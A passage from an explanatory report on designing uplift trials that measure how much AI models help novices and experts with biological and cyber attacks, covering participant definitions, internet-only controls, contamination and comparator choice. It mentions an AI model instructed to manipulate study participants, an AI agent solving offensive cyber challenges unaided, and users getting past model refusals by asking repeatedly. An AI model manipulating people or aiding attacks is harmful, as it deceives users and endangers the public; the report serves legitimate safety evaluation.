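If failures were equally likely at all 18 points and independent of each other, an average of 4.3 failures per protocol would leave about 0.7 per cent of protocols with none. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important signal, which on the same assumptions corresponds to more than about 0.6 per cent. With the Opus 4.6 trial, Anthropic tightened the limit to 1.8, which corresponds to about 15 per cent. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so these percentages are likely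 too low, but they show how halving the average number of failures can much more than double the share of protocols with none.

Anthropic also ran a trial on a more inventive task, in which 20 molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to devise new biological workflows. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those with the internet alone, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

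Experts also differ in how relevant their specialty is to the task. In another exercise, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence to construct a catastrophic scenario using Mythos Preview. All their plans had critical shortcomings, while experts in the relevant field consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. For that task, a typical biologist with a doctorate is closer to a trained non-expert than to an expert.

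In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, finds that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Without a control group, such evidence can't show which kind of user gains most.

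### Skill levels in a cybersecurity trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in cybersecurity, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a complete chain of steps, and half of them had AI tools. The trial separated novices from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

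On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Most estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains with or without AI, which is a floor effect. The larger gain among novices might mean that AI narrows gaps in skill, but it would also appear if many technical participants could finish the easiest chain unaided.

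Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These speedups are harder to interpret than the completion rates because they include only people who finished, and AI access may have changed who finished. For example, a slow novice who finishes only because of the AI makes the AI group look slower.

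Newer AI systems surpassed this result within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which the AI works on a computer by itself instead of only advising the user. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. Sperisen and colleagues ran the program themselves, so this was a test of AI alone, not another uplift study. But if a user only has to install a program and give it a simple instruction, prior skill should matter much less.

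A large contest produced the opposite pattern. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. Nobody assigned the AI at random, so the less-skilled teams that used it may have been weaker to begin with. The randomised trial is better evidence about cause and effect, but its tools were mostly chatbots, whereas the contest involved agents.

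### Which group matters most

People who favour testing experts first argue mainly that AI becomes useful to experts earlier than to novices. As in the ten-step example, a person who can correct an AI's mistakes benefits from a mediocre model, while a novice needs a very reliable one. If developers strengthen their safeguards only after novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. Some past attackers were also skilled. US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence scientist, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific training. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of Aum's botulinum toxin attack to a poor understanding of the bacterium, a specific gap of the kind a good adviser could fill.

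One reply is that the most capable experts don't need AI's help. If specialists can already construct feasible scenarios, as Anthropic found, AI may save them time without adding much to the danger. This reply is convincing for someone who could already complete every step, but weaker for a biologist who is competent in most of the work and stuck on one part. It also doesn't address the possibility that AI could help experts create something worse than existing threats. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents make specialised biological software more accessible to novices and allow experts to generate and test far more designs.

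The first reason to test novices is that they far outnumber specialists. In a hypothetical country with 100 million novices and 100,000 specialists, if one person in a million in each group wants to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.1 dangerous specialists. AI that raises a novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points then adds as many expected successful attacks as AI that raises a specialist's chance by 10 percentage points.

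The calculation assumes that specialists are no more likely than others to want or attempt such an attack, that they have no better access to laboratories, and that their attacks would do no more harm. Each assumption increases the share of the estimated risk that comes from novices. If one novice in 10,000 succeeds with AI, researchers would need to give AI to about 30,000 novices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. The calculation may be right about the danger, but a trial of normal size could not detect a change that small.

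People also disagree about how hard the practical work is. Many expect "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes from practice and is difficult to write down, to stop novices even if AI gives them perfect instructions. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that this barrier is weaker than it seems. They estimate that a person needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it; weeks to months to learn to carry out a protocol in order and on time; and years to learn to diagnose a fault that no manual describes. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

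The low completion rates in the laboratory trial described above count against the most pessimistic reading of these estimates. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and lasted eight weeks, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Expert trials are better for early warning, because an effect should appear in them sooner and take fewer participants to detect. Novice trials are better for estimating how many additional people could do harm. The early warning may be short, however. RAND's participants got stuck on the harder cyber challenges when using chatbots from August 2025, but agents from only about eight months later solved them.

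Much of the danger may also come from trained non-experts, who fall between novices and experts. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US colleges and universities awarded 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees in 2022. People with such degrees greatly outnumber specialists in dangerous viruses, can correct some of an AI's mistakes, and are less likely than novices to score zero on a realistic test. Several developers also describe a similar person in their thresholds. A team that can afford to test only one group would usually learn most from trained non-experts.

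### What a definition of "novice" has to state

A defensible definition of a non-expert participant sets both a minimum and a maximum level of training. OpenAI's trial required students to have taken at least one university-level biology course, but the students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general, or from comparing its student participants with the experts. Without a minimum, a trial may recruit many people who can't begin the task and so get the lowest possible score. The eligibility rules that Gupta and colleagues wrote for Amazon's threshold set both limits.

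Limits on participants' training and experience have to refer to the field tested. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of the "basic technical background" in its threshold for known weapons. That description covers both a civil engineer and a microbiology graduate, who would start a virology task with very different knowledge. The limits also have to treat coursework and practical experience separately. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, a limit of one year in a laboratory would admit people who have already learned most of the routine skills.

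A study that compares only "novices" and "experts" can leave out people with intermediate experience. For cybersecurity, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice-level tasks with less than one year of experience and expert-level tasks with typically more than ten, so someone with five years of experience fits neither description.

Years of experience and qualifications are only a rough guide to ability, so researchers should also give all participants a short test before assigning them to groups, and publish the range of scores. The definition of a novice must specify how much participants may learn during the study, since one of RAND's teams taught itself enough biology to write the best plan. If participants work in teams, the limits have to apply to the team's combined skills, because a team of four is not a novice team if one member has a biology degree.

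A study using a written biology task might define a novice as someone who has passed one to three university biology courses, has no life science degree, has spent no more than 40 hours in a laboratory and scored between 20 and 50 per cent on a screening test of basic methods. These numbers are debatable, and a trial of people with no scientific education would need lower ones. But with a definition this specific, another team could recruit similar people, and readers could check whether the participants resemble the person a threshold is about.

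## Internet-only control groups

Most uplift studies in biology let the control group use the open internet but forbid AI assistants. Researchers call this an internet-only control. Conditions under this label can differ enough to change a trial's result. It is also hard to keep control participants from using AI when a trial lasts more than a few hours.

### Why the internet became the usual comparison

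A control group should work the way the person of concern would have worked without AI, and before chatbots that person would have used the internet. Gupta and colleagues cite an early classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with dangerous uses. The exercise had no control group that tried to find the same information with a search engine.

When OpenAI and RAND ran their first trials, chatbots were new and most people still looked things up by searching the web. Both trials gave internet access to the AI group as well as the control group, which has since become standard practice. The difference between the groups measures how much AI helps beyond internet access alone. If a chatbot supplies a fact that a participant would have found after two minutes of searching, the chatbot saves her only two minutes.

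The case for using an internet-only control group is weaker now, because someone who can't use one company's model in 2026 would probably use another company's instead of giving up AI. The control still lets researchers measure how much AI assistance adds compared with having no AI, but they now have to create the no-AI condition artificially, with firewalls and rules.

### AI inside the ordinary internet

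An internet-only control group can still encounter AI output through summaries in search results, chatbots built into some discussion sites, and chatbot text that people post on ordinary web pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about this in its appendix on uplift studies and suggests restricting which search engines or sites the control group may use.

Suppose that 10 per cent of people pass a planning task with a search engine that shows no AI summaries, 16 per cent pass with one that does, and 30 per cent pass with a chatbot. A team that switches the summaries off would report an uplift of 20 percentage points and a risk ratio of 3, while a team that leaves them on would report 14 points and a ratio of 1.9. Both teams could describe their control group as internet-only. Gupta and colleagues call their own control condition a "traditional search engine", which doesn't make clear whether it showed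 AI summaries.

Even with AI search summaries switched off and chatbots blocked by a firewall, a control group can still find chatbot answers that people have copied into forums and how-to articles. The AI-written share of the web has presumably grown since 2023, so control groups in two trials run three years apart would get different help even if the rules were identical.

The time allowed is also part of the control condition. Gupta and colleagues had one group write an attack plan with the internet on the first day and revise it with the AI model on the second, and they call the improvement "revisionist uplift". The group that never had the model did not return for a second day, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending another day on the plan. The team's other measure avoids this problem because it compares plans that different people wrote from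 scratch on the first day.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the most detailed public account of an internet-only control. It reports a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of the 153 participants to the internet-only group and 77 to the group with AI. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

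The trial defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so many of them were closer to trained non-experts in coursework but not in practical skill.

They worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

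The table shows what the control group could use.

| Resource | Control group's access |
|---|---|
| Search engines, including image search | Full |
| Ordinary websites, including Wikipedia and YouTube | Full |
| Research papers, databases, online courses and textbooks | Full |
| Question-and-answer sites, discussion forums and social media | Reading only |
| Chatrooms, messaging apps and email | None |
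| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | None |

The AI group had the same access as the control group and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers added new models as those companies released them, so the AI group's tools improved during the trial while the control group's rules stayed the same.

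The ban on messages and forum posts kept participants from getting help from other people, which left the chatbot as the only source of answers to questions about a participant's own experiment. Outside the trial, a novice with a dying cell culture could describe it on a forum and might get a good reply the next day. If such replies are useful, the ban gives the control group less help than an ordinary hobbyist would have and raises the measured uplift. The ban is more realistic if the trial is meant to represent someone with a plan to hide, who might avoid asking strangers.

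Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

### Results of the trial

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it. The following table also shows the result for each task.

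| Task | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) | Difference (points) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69 | 55 | +14 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning (core) | 16 | 18 | −3 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18 | 12 | +6 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82 | 78 | +4 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
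| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 | +4 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who stayed in the programme, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). This second comparison deserves less weight because the people who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other, even though random assignment made the full groups comparable. The researchers also tested several tasks without using a stricter significance threshold for each, which raises the chance that at least one result looks significant by luck.

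The AI group also got further within tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group completed 21 of those steps when each step was compared separately. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps come in sequence. A group that gets ahead at the second step will often still be ahead at the third and fourth, even if AI helped only at the start.

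The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model combines information across tasks and allows for some participants being better than others throughout. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's shorter public summary gives this second range.

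The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it generalises from only five tasks. It makes a very large effect unlikely, but a doubling is well within the range. A ratio of 1.32 would add about two successes per hundred people to the control group's rate of 6.6 per cent.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be partly an artefact of the question, because the AI group could split its answers among several chatbots. But video also suits the task, since watching someone handle cells under sterile conditions teaches things that are hard to put into text. More than half of the control group learned cell culture without AI or a teacher, although many people think novices need to learn it in person. A trial that allowed only text would have had a weaker control group for this task and might have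 found a larger uplift with the same models.

### How a low success rate weakened the trial

Based on simulations from a pilot, the researchers expected 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. The pilot's prediction of the control group's success rate was close for cell culture (53 per cent against an actual 55) but far too high for cloning (58.5 per cent against 18) and virus production (42 per cent against 12). These errors compounded because the main measure required success at all three tasks.

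If AI had multiplied the success rate by about 2.15, as the plan assumed, it would have raised success from 6.6 per cent to about 14 per cent, a gap of less than 8 points instead of the planned gap of nearly 22. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would detect the smaller gap a little less than half the time, and 90 per cent power would take roughly 270 people in each group. With five successes in the control group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result. It had four, and three more would have put it two ahead of the control group.

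The main result is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference, and the ratio of 0.79 is no evidence that AI hurt performance. Researchers can learn a control group's true success rate only by running one, which is a good reason to run larger pilots.

Expert opinion was not a reliable substitute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before it was known. Thirty of the 77 were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

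| | Internet only (%) | With AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8 | 16 |
| Virologists (median) | 30 | 40 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The 17 virologists made the least accurate estimates for both groups. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. If a developer had asked virologists to estimate what novices can do with the internet, instead of measuring it, the estimate would have been more than four times too high. A new model that helped 25 per cent of novices complete the core tasks would then have seemed to offer no uplift, even though it had nearly quadrupled the real rate.

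After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They therefore expected better models to make little difference for years, but the reasons participants failed give cause to doubt that.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Cloning was the only task in which the AI group did slightly worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to solve a puzzle on paper, which a language model should be good at. They had to choose the correct pieces of DNA from a collection of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

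*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that many people in the AI group had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, including these people, as having asked for the correct ones, so the puzzle seemed to have caused few problems. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

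| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct DNA pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded in the laboratory, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The original count would have given 12 of 56 (21 per cent). The models had often given wrong advice, which participants with little background in biology would have struggled to recognise.

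The 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate for novices in general, since the people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper limit. It doesn't measure uplift, because it describes only people with AI. But it changes the explanation of the trial's result. A better chatbot may not help novices much if they fail because they lack manual skill, but it will help if they fail because the chatbot chose the wrong DNA.

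Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of the control group. This is a hypothetical best case for a single task, and only a new trial can show what novices do with newer models. But the possible difference is large enough to make the 2025 result a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

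A new trial would need a new control group. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a co-author of the Active Site trial says that one of its main achievements was measuring what novices can do without AI. He suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million. Reusing its control-group figure of 6.6 per cent to test new models would save money, but the new participants and the websites would differ from those of 2025, and without random assignment these differences could distort the comparison.

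### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

Contamination, or secret use of AI by control participants, makes the control group perform more like the treatment group. As before, let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the success rates with and without AI, so the true uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Suppose a share *c* of the control group secretly uses AI and gets its full benefit.

1. The secret users succeed at the rate *p*₁, and the rest of the control group at the rate *p*₀.
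2. The control group's overall success rate is therefore (1 − *c*) × *p*₀ + *c* × *p*₁.
3. Subtracting this from *p*₁ gives the observed difference, (1 − *c*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The observed difference is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − *c*. For example, 20 per cent of the office workers in the first section passed with AI, and 4 per cent passed without it.

| Control participants using AI (%) | Control pass rate (%) | Observed difference (points) | Observed risk ratio |
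|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 12 | 8 | 1.7 |

When few people succeed unaided, contamination reduces the ratio of the two groups' success rates much more than the difference between them. If AI makes success five times as likely and a tenth of the control group cheats by using it, the measured difference falls by a tenth, but the ratio falls by more than a quarter. A developer that treats a fivefold improvement as its warning sign would then miss the effect.

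Contamination also reduces statistical power. The number of participants a trial needs grows roughly with 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)², where *c* is the share of the control group that uses AI. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, the trial needs nearly 1.8 times as many participants as it would if none did.

Most control participants who secretly use a chatbot won't get the full benefit, because they consult it once or twice in the evening instead of working with it all day. If they get half the benefit, they dilute the measured effect half as much. On average, this contamination can shrink a positive effect but can't make it negative, so it doesn't explain why Active Site's control group did slightly better.

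Economists often call an estimate "conservative" when contamination has diluted it, since the true effect is probably larger. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) uses the word this way. In a safety test, however, the cautious error is to overestimate what AI adds, and contamination leads to underestimates.

Members of the treatment group who make little use of the AI can also dilute the result. Two of the 77 people in Active Site's AI group left within 48 hours without using it. In the cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those had to ask at least three more times. A trial with refusals measures the model together with its safeguards. That is the right test of a released product, but it understates what the model could do for someone who gets around the safeguards.

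### Measuring contamination

When they finished or dropped out of the Active Site trial, control participants answered a survey about whether they had used AI during the study. Of the 76 participants, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions) and seven did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change the trial's conclusions.

If those four had received the full benefit of AI, a true uplift of 10 points would have appeared as about 9.5. If the seven who didn't answer had also used it, making 11 of the 76, the same uplift would have appeared as about 8.6. Both reductions are small compared with the uncertainty from the small number of successes. However, the survey relies on honesty, and participants may have been reluctant to admit using AI because they had promised not to.

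*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes an online experiment in which researchers looked for traces of AI use in the control group. They recorded when control participants left the experiment's web page, which 31 per cent did. They found direct evidence of AI use for 6 per cent of the control group. Another 7 per cent had left the page and had text that suddenly grew by an amount common among people who used the assistant. The total of 13 per cent is an estimate, since it could include people who pasted in their own notes and miss people who used a chatbot on their phone and typed out the answer.

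In the treatment group, 84 per cent used the assistant, so being assigned to AI raised AI use by 71 percentage points, not 100. If AI helps users in both groups equally and doesn't affect non-users, the measured difference is 71 per cent of the effect of using AI, and dividing by 0.71 gives the full effect. More-educated control participants cheated more often than less-educated ones (15 per cent against 11), which could have made AI look less useful for more-educated people. But more-educated people in the treatment group also used the assistant more, which almost cancelled out the imbalance.

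It is safer to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, publish that result first, and then add the corrected estimate with its assumptions. Removing people who broke the rules from the control group is a harmless check when they number four out of 76, but removing more would undo the random assignment. Those people may be unusually resourceful, or unusually desperate after weeks of failure, and the treatment group would still include people like them.

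### Keeping AI out of the control group

Active Site supplied the laptops and phones that participants worked on, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked AI tools. Software recorded which applications and websites participants used. The two groups worked in separate rooms so that control participants couldn't see or overhear a chatbot's advice. Neither group was allowed to study the tasks at home.

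The ban on home study was the hardest to enforce, because for eight weeks participants went home to their own phones and computers. Between the second week and the eighth, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped, which may have made them more tempted to break the ban. Over the same period, the participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. A single supervised session, like the five hours in OpenAI's 2024 trial, is much easier to police. But it can't show what a persistent novice learns over two months, so researchers who want a more realistic timescale have to give up some control over contamination.

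Separate rooms do not help when participants already know each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends cluster randomisation here, which randomly assigns whole teams, classes or workplaces to receive AI or go without it. This prevents friends from sharing answers across groups. However, members of a team tend to succeed or fail together, so a trial with 20 teams of five provides less information than one with 100 people randomised individually.

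No barrier to AI use is complete, so researchers also need participants to admit any use that wasn't blocked. In an amnesty survey, researchers promise that nobody will lose pay or face any other penalty for admitting to AI use. The promise matters most when participants expect a bonus for following the rules, because an honest answer would otherwise seem to put the bonus at risk. Short, anonymous weekly surveys would rely less on memory than a single survey at the end, and would also reach people before they drop out. Researchers should ask which tool a participant used, for which task and how often, because they can correct the results much more accurately if they know that someone asked a few questions about cell culture than if they know only that the person used AI.

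## Control groups with supplied texts, older tools or earlier AI models

Researchers can use controls other than internet access alone. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies whose control participants could consult human experts or use other specialised software. Each alternative changes what a trial measures, usually in a predictable direction.

| What the control group gets | What the trial then measures | Measured uplift, compared with an internet-only control |
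|---|---|---|
| A textbook instead of the internet | What AI adds to one standard reference work | Usually higher |
| The internet and the key papers | What AI adds for someone who already has the right documents | Lower |
| The internet and a human expert | Whether AI can replace an adviser | Much lower, sometimes negative |
| The tools of a fixed past year | What AI and other new tools have added since that year | Higher |
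| The developer's previous AI model | What this release adds to the last one | Much lower |
| The best downloadable AI model | What this release adds to AI that nobody can withdraw | Lower, often much lower |

### Textbooks and supplied papers

To use a published method, a person has to find it and then understand it well enough to apply it. AI can help with both steps. If researchers give the control group the key paper, the trial no longer measures how much AI helps with finding it.

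In a hypothetical planning test, 40 per cent of people using the internet find the key paper, and 25 per cent of those produce a workable plan. With AI, 90 per cent find the paper, and 40 per cent of those produce a workable plan.

| Who receives the paper | Control group's success (%) | AI group's success (%) | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 36 | 26 | 3.6 |
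| Control group only | 25 | 36 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Both groups | 25 | 40 | 15 | 1.6 |

The full ratio of 3.6 is AI's effect on finding the paper (90 ÷ 40 = 2.25) multiplied by its effect on using it (40 ÷ 25 = 1.6). Giving the paper to both groups isolates the second effect. The calculation assumes that people use the paper equally well whether they found it or received it. But people who find the paper are probably more able than average, so giving it to everyone would raise the control group's success rate by less than the table shows.

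Giving participants a paper also shows them which of many published methods works, a hint that most would-be attackers don't get. This control therefore suits a threat in which the attackers already have a protocol but can't follow it, and it understates how much AI helps people starting from nothing. The internet-only participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* could read online textbooks but had to work out for themselves which ones to open.

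Replacing the internet with a textbook usually has the opposite effect, because participants lose search, forums and the videos that both groups in that trial found helpful. On a written test of standard knowledge, however, a good textbook might help them more than the internet would.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read information cards as a control, and the rest discussed the topic with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for at least five exchanges. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. Google DeepMind instructed the model to manipulate participants in half of the conversations and not to deceive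 them in the other half, with the same hidden aim in both.

On public policy and investment, both versions of the AI changed people's opinions more often than the cards did. On supplements, only the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing an opinion. Among people who already leaned the intended way or were neutral, the version told not to deceive strengthened opinions less often than the cards did.

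The AI would probably have looked more persuasive on all three topics if the control group had read nothing. The cards give a stricter test of what conversation adds to a one-sided text. But the cards and the AI also used different material, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of conversation. For example, the supplement cards contained invented reviews from a focus group. Giving control participants the AI's own arguments as plain text would have separated the effect of conversation from the effect of the material.

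### A human expert

Amazon's 2025 threshold for weapons describes a model that can give "expert-level, interactive instruction". Researchers could test for this directly by letting control participants ask a specialist questions.

When the control group can consult a specialist, a difference near zero between that group and the AI group is worrying. Suppose that 8 per cent of novices pass a task with the internet alone, 30 per cent pass when they can also consult a specialist, and 27 per cent pass with AI. The developer could truthfully report no uplift over expert help, even though its chatbot would be nearly as useful as a specialist and available to millions of people.

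A small trial can't establish that AI matches an expert, either. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that 3-point deficit would be about −16 to +10 points. The result also depends on whether the specialist is available for an hour a week or all day, and on how well she teaches. Few attackers could question a specialist at length without arousing suspicion, so this control represents a well-connected group better than an isolated individual.

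### The tools of a past year

OpenAI's reference date of 2021 sets a fixed baseline for comparison. Anthropic also used a fixed baseline, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. In May 2025, Anthropic compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources", and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year to work.

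Nobody can fully recreate the internet of an earlier year. Researchers can restrict searches by date and supply archived pages, but participants still know things they have learned since then, some of them from chatbots.

If the AI group uses today's internet and the control group uses an old one, the difference between their results also reflects every other improvement since the reference date, such as better instructional videos. In the earlier hypothetical study of 400 biology students, three of the new model's 22 points of uplift over 2021 came from better search engines and websites. Researchers can separate the effect of AI from these other improvements by adding a group with today's non-AI tools, as that study did.

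Some analysts estimate conditions without language models instead of recreating them in a trial. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates this baseline risk from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, then has specialists review the estimates. This approach can cover questions that no trial can, such as how often people attempt an attack. It is less reliable for estimating what novices can achieve, since the virologists who forecast the Active Site result overestimated the internet-only group's success more than fourfold.

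### The previous model and the best downloadable model

Comparing a new model with its predecessor measures what the release itself changes. In 2024, UK AISI compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one. In a trial with people, the improvement is often too small to detect. In the same hypothetical study, 24 per cent passed with last year's model and 27 per cent with the new one. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 3,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, but only about 60 in each group for the gap between 8 and 27 per cent. A small trial that finds no significant improvement over the previous model is therefore very weak evidence that the new one is safe.

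The control and treatment groups' models need the same safeguards. If the control group uses a public version that refuses dangerous questions and the treatment group uses an unfiltered one, the difference in their results partly reflects the filters. An older model can also change or become unavailable. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the research team could no longer use the earlier version.

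Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download one and keep an unchanged copy. This also makes them dangerous, because a developer can't withdraw or repair every copy after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the risk of releasing such a model depends on what it adds to existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies.

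OpenAI applied this idea to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares it with three existing downloadable models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with closed models. OpenAI gave more weight than in previous releases to what gpt-oss added to existing technology, because it would have few ways to intervene after release. The comparison used the models' own scores, so it did not measure human uplift.

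The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while models well below them would need only simplified evaluation. But closed models usually have filters and monitoring, and users can remove such safeguards from a model they download. An open-weight model well below the best closed models could therefore still be the most capable one that an attacker can use without safeguards. For misuse, the best existing open-weight model is often a more relevant comparison than the best closed model.

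### How small steps add up

If each new model is compared only with the previous one, a large total increase can go unnoticed. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that more than doubles the success rate of its comparator. The developer releases five models in turn, and the table shows the percentage of novices who pass the same test with each.

| System | Pass rate (%) | Gain over predecessor (points) | Ratio to predecessor | Ratio to first system |
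|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 | 12 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 55 | 13 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 70 | 15 | 1.27 | 3.5 |

The last system's rate is 3.5 times the first's, but the developer never reaches its limit because no system doubles its predecessor's rate. If the developer had compared each later system with the first, the third would have crossed the limit.

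With each release, the ratio to the predecessor's score shrinks while the gain in percentage points grows, so someone who saw only the ratios might think that progress was slowing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for a related reason, which is that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks. After the fourth system, the limit is also out of reach, because even a score of 100 per cent would be only 1.8 times the fourth system's 55 per cent.

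The outcome also depends on the release schedule. If the developer had skipped the three intermediate systems, the fifth would have followed the first directly and crossed the limit easily. The same system would then have needed stronger safeguards only because the developer released less often.

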